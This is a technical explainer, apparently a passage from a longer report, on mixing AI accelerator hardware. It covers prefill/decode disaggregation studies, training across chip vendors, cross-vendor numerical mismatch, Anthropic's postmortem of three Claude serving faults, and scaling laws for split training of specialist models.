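| Memory | 64 GB GDDR7 | 80 GB HBM3 | 80 GB HBM3 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Estimated cost of chip and memory | $493 | $907 | $1,035 |
| Prefill speed relative to H100 | 1.08 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Decode speed relative to H100 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues then worked out how many eight-chip machines a service would need to handle 70 requests a second within fixed limits on delay. They used BLOOM-176B, a 176-billion-parameter model, and records of real traffic from Microsoft. For coding requests, with a median of 1,500 tokens in and 13 out, the service would need 36 H100 machines if every machine handled both phases, or 25 if each phase had its own H100s. The specialised system would also need 25 machines, 18 for prefill and 7 for decode, but they would cost 41% less to make. For chatbot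 conversations, with a median of 1,020 tokens in and 129 out, the service would need 23 H100 machines or 25 specialised ones, 8 for prefill and 17 for decode, and the specialised machines would cost 19% less to make.

This comparison is fairer than most because the uniform baseline also separates the phases and both systems meet the same performance target. But all the results are simulated, including those for the H100s, and the new chips are assumed to have the same connections between chips and machines as the H100. The cost estimate covers only silicon and memory, with memory assumed to cost $3 per gigabyte for GDDR7 and $9 for HBM. It excludes packaging, manufacturing masks and design work, which a company would have to pay for on two new chips. Buyers also pay the seller's margin, so lower manufacturing costs may not lead to lower prices.

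The savings rise with the price of HBM, but less than proportionally. At $6 per gigabyte, the same machine counts would still save about 32% for coding and 16% for conversation. At $12, they would save about 47% and 20%.

### Cheap memory for prefill, on real hardware

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HBM Is Not All You Need*, built a system of this kind from chips already on sale. Four Tenstorrent cards, which use GDDR memory and cost about $1,300 each, handle prefill, and one A100 handles decode. The uniform alternative is two A100s, one for each phase. When an A100 processes a 4,000-token prompt, it leaves about 97% of its HBM bandwidth unused, so using cheaper memory for prefill sacrifices little performance.

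The measure was *goodput*, the rate of requests that a system can serve while at least 90% of them stay within set limits on delay. The tests used four Qwen3 models:

| Model | Prompt / answer (tokens) | Goodput relative to two A100s | Goodput per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 512 / 512 | 0.5× | 0.8× |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 / 384 | 2.3× | 3.5× |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,048 / 256 | 3.2× | 4.8× |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 / 64 | 1.85× | 3.0× |

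The mixed system does worse on the smallest model because one A100 finishes a 512-token prompt in tens of milliseconds, faster than the four cards can. With bigger models and longer prompts, a single A100 cannot keep up with the prefill. The price comparison counts only the accelerators and assumes one A100 costs as much as twelve Tenstorrent cards.

The baseline is weaker than it looks, because each A100 was tied to one phase and could not help when the other fell behind. Wei and colleagues did not test two A100s that each handle whole requests, although they found that undivided serving can match or beat the divided A100 pair on models up to 14B. They did test an idealised arrangement of the mixed hardware that kept each request on either the A100 or the Tenstorrent cards and divided traffic between them in the best possible way. On the 32B model, splitting requests beat this by only 1.1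 times, so most of the gain over two A100s came from using cheap cards rather than from dividing each request.

The Tenstorrent cards store the cache in their own number format, and the A100 converts it as it reads. The system sends each layer's cache while the cards compute later layers. This overlap saves little time on a single request, because the transfer takes at most 49 milliseconds and prefill takes about 0.9 seconds. Under steady load, however, it keeps transfers from delaying the next request.

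### A split across two data centres

A company may own suitable chips in different cities. *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does prefill in one data centre and most of the decode in another, over ordinary long-distance links. The researchers were interested in mixing vendors, and the five unnamed chips they tested internally varied widely. One reached 81% of an H100 machine's speed in prefill and 210% in decode, while another reached 25% and 3.5%. The full system, however, used only Nvidia GPUs, with H100s for prefill and H200s, which have faster memory, for decode.

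The connection was just 20 Gb/s, and sending a large cache could take almost 19 seconds. But the workload consists of AI agents that keep extending the same context, so on average the decode side already holds 90% of each cache. When it holds much less, a small group of H100s in the first data centre starts the answer while the cache is in transit. The remote H200s then receive the text written so far, recompute its part of the cache and continue the answer. This relay group produced 6.2% of all output tokens. Compared with a plain split across the same link, it cut the 90th-percentile wait for the first token from 18.3 to 9.8 seconds.

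The mixed system of 43 H100 and 32 H200 machines served 11.5 requests a second running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 9.0 for the baseline of 88 H100 machines in one data centre. At the prices Wang and colleagues estimate, the mixed system served 32% to 37.5% more requests per unit of cost.

Much of this gain may come from the H200 and little from mixing the two chips. Each decode copy of the model needed three H100 machines but only two H200 machines, and the paper has no all-H200 baseline. If an H200 machine does prefill exactly as well as an H100 machine, a uniform H200 cluster with the same number of model copies would need 72 machines and, at the paper's prices, cost 6% to 10% more than the mixed system. That difference would be the advantage of mixing if both systems served the same traffic. Mixing might still be sensible for a company that already owns the H100s.

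### Splitting more finely

The steps within decode also differ, and Nvidia's pairing already separates attention from the feed-forward step. In *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study how far to divide the work. They compared four arrangements: no split, a split between prefill and decode, a split between attention and feed-forward, and a four-way split combining both. For each arrangement, a search program chose the hardware within a fixed budget. Answers averaged 1,000 tokens, and prompts ranged from 10 tokens to a million.

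With custom chips and a fixed power budget, the results depended heavily on the length of the prompt:

- With prompts as long as the answers or much shorter, no split was best for all eight models. The four-way split averaged 0.48 times the unsplit throughput at equal lengths.
- With prompts ten times as long as the answers, the four-way split averaged 2.1 times the unsplit throughput.
- With prompts 100 times as long, it beat the unsplit system for every model, by 1.05 to 1.92 times, and was the best arrangement for six of the eight.
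- With prompts 1,000 times as long, its average lead fell to 1.27 times, and Forys and colleagues suggest that the decode chips increasingly stood idle.

Dividing only attention from feed-forward never beat the unsplit system in the model-by-model comparisons.

This is consistent with the break-even condition, under which long answers favour a split. The condition compares the time for one request when a faster decode chip is already available, whereas the simulation compares total throughput at equal budgets. If almost all the work is decode, a designer can make every chip a decode chip, and a separate group for prefill adds little.

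With commercial GPUs and a fixed hourly cost, splitting requests more finely than into prefill and decode mostly didn't help. For prompts 100 times as long as the answers, the two-way split matched or beat the four-way split for six of the eight models. The search had chosen H100s for 31 of the 32 stages, so the stages ran on nearly identical hardware. Attention and feed-forward need different ratios of arithmetic to memory speed, but the available GPUs vary too little in that ratio.

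The GPU results are erratic, though. At equal prompt and answer lengths, the two-way split's throughput ranged from 0.01 to 2.64 times that of the unsplit system. The lowest figure probably reflects a bad configuration more than a drawback of splitting. Forys and colleagues checked the parts of their simulator against real GPUs but did not check its predictions for a whole service.

The best place to divide a model also depends on its design. Many recent models use *subquadratic attention*, in which most layers read a fixed amount of stored context however long the text becomes. In Gemma 4 31B, 50 of the 60 layers read only the latest 1,024 tokens. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026) propose moving such layers whole onto SRAM-only chips, such as Groq's. The GPUs would still handle prefill and the few steps that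 must read the full cache. For Gemma, data would then cross between the chips only around every sixth layer, whereas splitting attention from feed-forward requires two crossings in every layer.

The team, most of whom work at Nvidia, ran the test on eight B200 GPUs, with four throttled to imitate SRAM chips, rather than on real Groq chips. Compared with the best GPU-only arrangement, the new split produced on average 31% to 56% more tokens per joule, depending on the model. It kept 63% to 97% of the throughput while drawing an estimated 57% of the power.

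The gains depend heavily on that power estimate, which counts 120 watts for each throttled GPU and leaves out 258 watts for HBM and other circuits that an SRAM chip would not have. Including those watts for each of the four GPUs would shrink the average gains to about 5% to 25%. A real SRAM chip would differ from both estimates because it has idle power of its own.

Tschand and colleagues also calculated how Rubin GPUs and Groq racks would perform together within a fixed power budget. The pairing could give each user 2.7 to 3.4 times the highest speed of GPUs alone, without speculative decoding. But when users accept slower answers, GPUs alone reach 1.1 to 2.1 times the pairing's peak throughput. The delay each time data crossed between chips mattered more than the link's bandwidth, because the messages are small and frequent. Bandwidth matters more when a whole KV cache is sent once.

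### When the workload changes

Most of these comparisons hold the workload steady. Wei and colleagues fixed the prompt and answer lengths for each model, and Forys and colleagues chose new hardware for every ratio of prompt to answer. An operator has to buy the chips before knowing what requests will arrive. If demand shifts, specialised chips can sit idle, whereas the operator could reassign identical ones.

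SPAD's cluster for coding has 18 prefill and 7 decode machines to serve 70 requests a second, but conversation at the same rate needs 8 and 17. If every machine kept its role after a switch to conversation, the 7 decode machines could handle only about 29 requests a second, and about 15 of the prefill machines would be idle.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting either chip run either phase. In their simulation, moving 8 of the prefill machines to decode raises throughput to 55 requests a second. The table compares this with identical H100s bought for the original workload. The first and last rows are estimates that scale the paper's machine counts in proportion.

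| Requests per second after the change | Coding cluster, now serving conversation | Conversation cluster, now serving coding |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised chips, roles fixed | 29 | 31 |
| Specialised chips, roles reassigned | 55 | 60 |
| Identical H100s | 76 | 64 |

Reassignment recovers most, but not all, of the lost capacity. The paper still reports savings of 11% to 43% after a change of workload or model (23% and 11% for the two changes of workload), because it compares the specialised cluster with just enough H100s to match its reduced throughput. This comparison is fair for cost per request, but an operator who has promised 70 requests a second must also add machines.

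At equal spending, SPAD's specialised machines would still outperform the H100s after the workload changes, but only if they can switch roles. The H100s for coding cost 1.7 times as much as the specialised cluster, so the same money would buy enough specialised machines to handle about 94 conversation requests a second, against 76 for the H100s. With fixed roles, those machines would handle only about 49.

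To allow this flexibility, Zhang and colleagues left more arithmetic capacity in the decode chip than decode needs, because a smaller chip would have been too slow at prefill. More specialised hardware is less adaptable. The GPU can take over decode when the GroqRack is full, but moving the GroqRack to prefill would hardly help, because it processed at most about 400 prompt tokens a second, against 16,000 for one A100.

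The simulation also compares steady workloads without modelling the transition between them. Real traffic can shift within a day, and machines that change roles too late will miss their latency limits. Zhang and colleagues suggest forecasting the load and keeping a reserve of ordinary GPUs, such as H100s, that can handle either phase. This reserve reduces the saving because each H100 costs more to make than the specialised chip it replaces.

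## Training and serving one model on chips from several makers

Companies also mix hardware by giving different chips the same job. They train one model on several makers' chips, or run copies of it on each, often because they can't get enough of one kind. The uniform alternative is to use one maker's chips for everything. When each kind of chip runs its own copy, little data has to move between them, and the main extra work is checking that the copies behave alike. Two chips can give different answers to the same prompt even when neither is faulty.

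### Why two chips disagree

Language models do most of their arithmetic in low-precision number formats, commonly BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0078125 apart. The chip rounds each result to the nearest value, or to the one whose last binary digit is even if two are equally near. Because of this rounding, the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total.

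*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 1, 0.00390625 (exactly half a step) and about 0.0039368 (slightly more than half a step). The exact sum is about 1.00784.

- If the chip adds the half step to 1 first, it gets a tie and rounds down to 1. Adding the third number then gives slightly more than half a step above 1, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
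- If the chip adds the third number to 1 first, it rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding the half step then gives another tie, which this time rounds up to 1.015625.

Both chips followed the format's rules, but their totals differ by a full step. In FP32, a 32-bit format with steps 65,536 times finer, adding in either order gives the same total. Finer formats make such differences smaller and rarer but don't remove them.

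A model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and a chip divides that work among many circuits. The order of the additions depends on the chip and on its *kernels*, the small programs that carry out single operations such as multiplying two matrices. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists other influences, including the number of chips that share a layer.

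Fuadi and colleagues traced one cause of disagreement between chips by multiplying the same matrices on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210. More than nine in ten results differed, both with the makers' own software and with a common kernel that fixed the order of the large blocks of work. When the chips added the products strictly one at a time, every result agreed. The disagreement therefore arose inside the chips' built-in matrix instructions, which the usual software settings don't control.

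Switching from BF16 to another number format does not always work. FP16, also a 16-bit format, has finer steps than BF16 but can't represent numbers above 65,504. One layer of Jais 8B, an Arabic-English model, produces values of about 120,000, so the model fails outright in FP16.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score, or *logit*. In greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, the program always picks the token with the highest logit. Around a score of 20, BF16 values are 0.125 apart. Suppose one chip gives "The" a score of 20.125 and "It" a score of 20, while another chip rounds differently and gives "It" 20.25 instead. The first chip's answer begins with "The" and the second chip's with "It". Each later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers can diverge completely.

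*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The top token usually had a large lead, with a median of 4 to 19 logits depending on the model. But at about 1% of positions the lead was under 0.1 logits, and switching GPUs changed the lead by a median of 0.063.

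These figures imply that each token has roughly a 0.2% to 0.5% chance of changing. A 12-token answer would then change 2% to 6% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer 85% to 99% of the time. In the tests, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and the problem set. Answer length also seems to matter when the chips come from different makers. Fuadi and colleagues found that 6.5% of Jais's answers, which averaged 12.5 tokens, differed between the Nvidia and AMD chips. About two thirds differed for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that wrote 1,024 tokens each time.

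A model can answer differently on another chip without being less accurate. When Fuadi and colleagues brought the AMD chip's logits for Jais much closer to Nvidia's, the model's score on the MMLU exam rose only from 60.86% to 61.00%, a difference small enough to be chance. Scores can vary more on small tests. According to Cooper and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and software set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers could account for that variation.

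Uniform systems can also produce different outputs for the same input, because kernels may add numbers in a different order when other requests share the batch. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, up to 25% of repeated runs on the same GPU produced different text. Only variation above this level should be attributed to mixing chips.

The differences matter more when another program uses the model's probabilities directly. In *distillation*, for example, a small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Fuadi and colleagues trained two students identically, except that one student's teacher ran on Nvidia chips and the other's on AMD chips. The students gave different answers to 431 MMLU questions, or 3.1% of the exam, although their scores were within 0.2 points of each other. Changing the order of the training data altered 2,445 answers, but a developer can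 keep the data order constant and often can't choose which chip a cloud service uses.

### Ling: moving a training run between chips

During training, these differences carry forward from step to step, because each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the Ling Team at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay, describes how the team trained Ling-Plus on five kinds of hardware. Ling-Plus is a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, of which it uses 28.8 billion for each token, and its main training run covered 9 trillion tokens. The team does not name the chips, but gives each one's specifications and estimated fair price in yuan. The last column below is peak speed divided by price.

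| Device | Peak speed (teraflops) | Memory (GB) | Yuan per hour | Teraflops per yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | 53 |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | 27 |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | 31 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | 36 |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | 26 |

The team estimates that training on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan on Device D, the fastest, and 5.08 million on lower-specification hardware, a saving of 20%. This is mostly evidence for using cheaper chips rather than for mixing them. Only Device A offers more peak speed per yuan than Device D, so it probably accounts for most of the saving, and a run entirely on Device A might have saved at least as much. Supply was the reason to use several kinds of chip. The team ranks Device A as the most available of the five and Device D as the second scarcest.

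Before moving the run to each new platform, the team compared basic operations and communication between chips, allowing for small rounding errors. These tests passed, but the training loss still behaved differently after a move. The engineers then compared whole parts of the model, such as attention and the *router*, which chooses the experts for each token. They found differences in how the software split layers across chips and calculated an auxiliary loss, as well as communication errors and mistakes in the updates that reached the router. Many of these were ordinary software faults rather than unavoidable rounding errors. Faults that looked negligible in a short test could build up over many steps and change where the loss settled.

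The team also encountered *loss spikes*, sudden jumps in the training loss. Short spikes did little harm, but longer ones could lower test scores almost to the level of random guessing. The paper attributes the spikes mainly to unlucky combinations of training data and the optimiser's internal state, and sometimes to malfunctioning chips or slow machines. It does not attribute them to mixing hardware. When a spike occurred, the system skipped that update and put the data in a later batch. If the spike persisted, the system lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters.

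Ling-Plus scored almost the same with Device A as with Device D, within one point on 18 of 22 tests. The largest gap was on AIME 2024, where it scored 33.3% with A and 26.7% with D, a difference of two problems out of 30.

The saving of 1.27 million yuan per trillion tokens would come to at most 11.4 million yuan over the 9-trillion-token run. This figure covers only computing, so the cost of the engineers' time for alignment would reduce it. Later models can reuse some of that work. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the next generation of Ling, compares one model's training loss on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs with its loss on other GPUs. The difference fluctuated around zero and averaged less than 0.1%.

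### H2: several makers' chips in one training job

Ling's approach moves a job from one kind of chip to another. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used up to four kinds of chip together on each training step. The team, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, trained a 100-billion-parameter model with 96 layers. They first measured each of the four unnamed kinds of chip in its own cluster of 256.

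| Chip | Arithmetic speed relative to an A100 | Memory (GB) | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5–1 | 96 | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5–1 | 64 | 143.7 |
| C | below 0.5 | 32 | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5–2 | 32 | 99.5 |

Chip D has the fastest arithmetic but comes third in training because it has too little memory and must keep moving data to and from the host computer.

H2 divides the model into a pipeline of stages. Each stage holds consecutive layers, uses only one kind of chip and passes its results to the next stage. Training data goes through in small portions, called micro-batches, so that all the stages can work at once. The early stages hold intermediate results for more micro-batches at a time, so H2 assigns them the chips with the most memory. It also decides how many layers to give each kind of chip based on the chip's speed and memory.

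Training of this kind is *synchronous*: no chip can begin the next step until every stage has finished the current one and updated its parameters. H2 estimates the time for a step as

T = the largest value, over all stages i, of [ b·Tᵢ + Uᵢ + the sum of Tⱼ over the other stages ]

Here b is the number of micro-batches, Tᵢ is the time stage i needs for one of them, and Uᵢ is the time it needs to update its parameters. The last term is the time the pipeline spends filling or draining. With many micro-batches, b·Tᵢ dominates, so the slowest stage largely determines the overall speed.

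Suppose a 15-layer model has three stages of five layers each. Two stages use chips that take 0.2 seconds per layer, and the third uses chips that take 0.3 seconds. For 64 micro-batches, ignoring updates, a step takes 64 × 1.5 + 2 = 98 seconds. Moving one layer from the slow stage to a fast one cuts this to 64 × 1.2 + 2.2 = 79 seconds. Tang and colleagues found an effect of similar size in H2's tests. On a cluster with 384 of Chip A and 1,024 of Chip B, each step took 26% longer when they divided the work uniformly.

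Efficiency here is a mixed cluster's throughput as a percentage of the combined throughput of the same chips in separate uniform clusters. It was 109% with three kinds of chip (768 in all) and 104% with all four kinds (1,024 chips). A result above 100% is possible because the mixed cluster can assign work to suit each chip. Chip B is fast but short of memory, so in a uniform cluster it has to discard intermediate results and recompute them. In the mixed pipeline, Chip A can take the stages that need the most memory, so Chip B has less to recompute.

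These percentages are for batches of training data that grew with the number of chips. When the batch stayed at the size used for a single 256-chip cluster, efficiency fell to 90% and 77%. Mixing chips causes only part of this loss, because splitting the same batch across a larger uniform cluster would also leave each chip with less work.

The baseline is useful for an owner who already has all these chips, but a buyer starting from nothing could choose the best one. At 109% efficiency, the three-way cluster processes about 119 tokens per second per chip, compared with 144 for Chip B alone. If Chip B kept that speed in a larger cluster, 768 of them would be about a fifth faster than the mixed cluster. The mixed cluster could still be better value if Chips A and C were cheap enough, but H2 gives no prices.

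The correctness test was also limited. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each kind of chip and compared its loss with the loss on an A100. The average differences were 0.4% to 1.2%, below their limit of 1.5%. Ling's training suggests that 300 steps may be too few to reveal faults that accumulate slowly.

### Ways around the slowest chip, and later systems

Synchronising less often also reduces waiting. Ling's team used EDiT, in which groups of chips train separate copies of the model for a while and then merge them. The groups can stop at a set time instead of after a set number of steps, so faster chips do more steps before each merge. The team projects speed-ups of up to 66% over fully synchronous training when some machines lag. But the copies drift apart between merges, so the method has to filter out or reduce the influence of copies whose changes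 look abnormal.

Moving data directly between different makers' chips is also difficult, because each maker supplies its own communication software. H2 limits the problem by passing only intermediate results between unlike chips and adding up parameter updates only among chips of the same type. *HetCCL* (2026) addresses the harder task of joint operations across makers' chips, and notes that it is difficult to write summation code that works on every maker's hardware.

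Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, first sent data between the two makers' chips through the host computers' processors and memory. They then built a direct route that avoids the host's memory. With it, a mixed system reached up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system, which is the more useful baseline for a buyer. That result came from models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

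Some newer work instead mixes chip generations from one maker. *ETH* (2026) tests one cluster with three versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B and another with two kinds of Nvidia GPU. Owners who buy new chips every year or two may face this problem more often than that of mixing makers. It is also milder, because they don't have to make two makers' software work together.

### Three faults in Claude

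Serving the same model on several makers' chips needs no shared training step, since each chip can answer its own requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail what can still go wrong. The company ran its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, and customers could reach them through the Claude API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some answers worse.

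| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Lost tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 5 | August 25 | August 25 or 26 |
| Platform | All three services | Claude API, on TPUs | Claude API, on TPUs |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| First fix | September 4 | September 2 | September 4 |
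| Days until first fix | 30 | 8 | 9 or 10 |

Anthropic mistakenly sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and the misrouted share peaked at 16% on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much worse service than average. Misrouting was rarer on Bedrock, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI, where it stayed below 0.0004%. The fix did not reach every service until September 18.

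A faulty setting, meant to make the TPU servers faster, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Users who wrote in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration when the system chose the next token. The model calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's compiler converted some operations to FP32 to save time, so two operations could identify different tokens as the most likely. Anthropic had added a workaround for one case of this in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second problem. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes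 and model configurations. Anthropic withdrew the August change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also withdrew the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the fault there.

Anthropic does not give a separate date for the discovery of each fault. Users began to complain in early August, and the company opened an investigation late that month. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the matter as resolved on September 17.

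Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so scores hardly changed. Tests on a correctly configured server could not reveal that live requests were going to the wrong one. The third fault also appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

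None of the three faults arose because two makers' chips produced different results. The routing fault could have happened in a data centre of identical chips, and the other two were specific to TPUs, so a company that used only TPUs could have had them too. Mixed hardware contributed indirectly, because each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, which gives engineers more code to maintain and more places where faults can go unnoticed. It also slowed the diagnosis, because the symptoms and their frequency varied between platforms and the complaints seemed to contradict one another. But using several platforms also limited the damage, since the two TPU faults did not affect customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI.

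### Testing whether two deployments match

The simplest test is to run the same inputs on both chips and compare the results with stored reference outputs. This works well for single operations and catches many software errors, but requiring identical numbers is too strict for whole models. Fuadi and colleagues found that only 9% of Jais's logits were identical on the Nvidia and AMD chips, even though neither chip was faulty.

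Comparing test scores is too lenient a check because it can miss small faults. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers, its score falls by about 0.64 percentage points. On a 1,000-question test, the standard error from random variation is about 1.3 points, which can hide the drop. The test would need more than 15,000 questions for the drop to be twice the standard error.

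Comparing the probabilities statistically is more sensitive. The tester gives both chips the same fixed text and compares their predictions at every position, so an early difference doesn't make later predictions incomparable. Fuadi and colleagues measure the average gap between the two chips' logits, the distance between their probability distributions, and how often their top five tokens appear in the same order. A tester can first measure how much two healthy deployments normally differ, then look for larger gaps.

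Even this would have missed Claude's third fault, which occurred after the model had calculated its probabilities. Testers also have to check the tokens that users receive, at realistic batch sizes and on servers that handle live traffic. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems, and it added a check for unexpected characters before new releases.

Testers can also mistake differences in software for differences in hardware. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests over two calendar days, the change of date alone produced a difference of up to 38% between GPUs on prompts that would otherwise have matched.

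Engineers can try to remove the disagreement instead of measuring it. *Batch-invariant kernels* add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests share the batch. Cooper and colleagues report that a set of these kernels from the company Thinking Machines Lab slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. The kernels make repeated runs agree on one kind of GPU, but not across different kinds.

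Another approach, LayerCast, stores the parameters in BF16 but does the calculations in FP32. Across Cooper and colleagues' three Nvidia GPUs, it cut the share of problems for which the generated text differed to 0.51% or less. Their own kernels also fix the order of addition, which eliminated the remaining differences in all but one of the 12 combinations of model and test. These kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but they can't use the GPU's fast matrix units, whose arithmetic varies between generations. Cooper and colleagues think the method could in principle work on chips from different makers, but call this an open problem.

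Between Nvidia and AMD, Fuadi and colleagues found that higher precision helped some models and not others:

| Change on the AMD chip | Effect | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais in FP32 | Squared logit error falls by 43% | 3.15× | 2.55× |
| Jais in FP32, except its feed-forward layers | Keeps 94% of that improvement | 1.30× | 2.02× |
| OLMoE in FP32 | Squared logit error rises by 11% | 1.24× | 1.98× |

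OLMoE's error rose because the AMD chip no longer rounded in the same way as the Nvidia reference, which still used BF16, and so sent some tokens to different experts. When both chips used FP32, 98.4% of OLMoE's answers were identical, compared with about a third when both used BF16. A company that needs identical answers may therefore have to run both sets of chips in FP32, which is slower.

Most services don't need exactly the same output from every chip. A chatbot can give two equally good answers to the same question, so checking that quality stays the same is enough. Exact agreement matters more to a bank that must reproduce an old answer for an auditor, or to programmers who need to know whether a changed result comes from their own code. Cooper and colleagues describe a system called LLM-42 that does the extra work only for such requests. It generates text quickly, periodically checks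 it against a slower repeatable calculation and goes back if the two differ. However, it works only among GPUs of the same design.

### What companies get in return

The clearest benefit of using chips from several makers is a larger supply. Anthropic says its three hardware platforms give it the capacity and geographic spread to serve users worldwide. Peake reports that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips and has arranged for up to a million TPUs. At that scale, relying on one maker's chips may mean running a smaller service. Tang and colleagues point out that a team that can train on mixed chips doesn't have to wait for a large enough uniform cluster to become free.

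A second supplier should also improve a buyer's bargaining position. Once a company has adapted its models to another maker's chips and checked them there, it can credibly threaten to move its orders. OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware, according to Peake, so both have an alternative to Nvidia. It is hard to tell how much this lowers prices, because large chip contracts are mostly private.

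Using several platforms also gives some protection against failures. A compiler fault or a shortage may affect only one maker's chips, as the two TPU faults did. But traffic can move to other chips only if they have spare capacity, and a fault in shared software, such as request routing, can still affect every platform.

These benefits are more likely to justify the extra work at a large company. Anthropic has to validate every infrastructure change on all its platforms and configurations. Much of that work is the same for a thousand chips as for a million, so a large operator can spread it over far more requests. A small company that can get all the chips it needs from one maker would do much of the same work for much less benefit.

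## Training specialist models from a shared start

A developer with a fixed training budget can spend it all on one general model or divide it among several specialists, each trained on one domain, such as law or program code. Specialists trained from scratch would each have to learn grammar and common facts, so most projects first train one shared model and then specialise copies of it. It is difficult to decide how much of the budget to spend on the shared model.

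### Split training

Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, call this method split training. The group, mostly at Apple, proceeded as follows:

1. An algorithm sorted a large collection of web documents into 16 clusters by similarity of meaning. These clusters served as the domains.
2. The researchers trained one model on the whole collection for D tokens.
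3. They made 16 copies and trained each on its own cluster for D′ tokens.
4. When a query arrives, a router compares its opening with the centre of each cluster and gives the whole query to the model for the nearest one.

Training uses D shared tokens and D′ more for each of the 16 specialists, or D + 16 × D′ tokens in total. A shared token can improve all 16 models, while a specialist token improves only one. Giving every specialist one more token takes 16 tokens, so training the specialists separately becomes worthwhile when this lowers the average loss more than 16 further shared tokens would.

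How soon that happens depends on how much the domains overlap. Seto and colleagues trained a tiny model on two lists of 80,000 invented names and phone numbers, with too small a budget to learn everything. When the two lists were identical, longer shared training always helped. When the lists shared half their entries or none, accuracy peaked when the shared phase used 20% to 40% of the compute. Beyond that, accuracy eventually fell to zero, because one model of that size could not memorise both lists. Language models with 1.3 billion parameters behaved similarly on pairs of real clusters, where more shared training helped with the two most similar clusters and mostly hurt with less similar ones.

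### The scaling law

To find a good splitting point without trying every option, Seto and colleagues fitted a formula for a model's loss on one domain, k:

L = E₀ + E_Δ + A / (D_k^α₁ + c·D^α₂) + B / N^κ

E_Δ = E_p / { [1 + (N/N_s)^γ₁] × [1 + (D_k/D_s)^γ₂] }

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of shared tokens and D_k the number of specialist tokens. The other symbols are constants that the fit determines. The four terms have different roles:

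- E₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and specialist training, because text is never fully predictable.
- E_Δ is the extra loss of a model that has to divide its capacity among many domains. It shrinks as the model grows or specialises.
- The term with A is the loss from too little training text. Shared tokens also reduce it, with c and α₂ setting how much they count for this domain.
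- The term with B is the loss from having too few parameters.

Specialists can outperform a general model because of E_Δ, which leaves a model of a given size with some extra loss if it has no specialist training, however much shared text it is trained on. The group's estimate that a general model would need up to 50 times as much data to match the specialists probably depends heavily on this assumption. Within the range they tested, though, the law predicted well. After fitting it to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, they predicted the losses of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012.

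The paper gives allowed ranges for most of the constants but not their fitted values, so readers can't calculate a new allocation from the formula. In one reported allocation, for the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a budget of 720 billion tokens, the formula gave 340 billion, or 47%, to the shared phase. The remaining 380 billion left about 24 billion for each of the 16 specialists. Each specialist therefore learned from 364 billion tokens in all, about half as many as a general model with the same budget.

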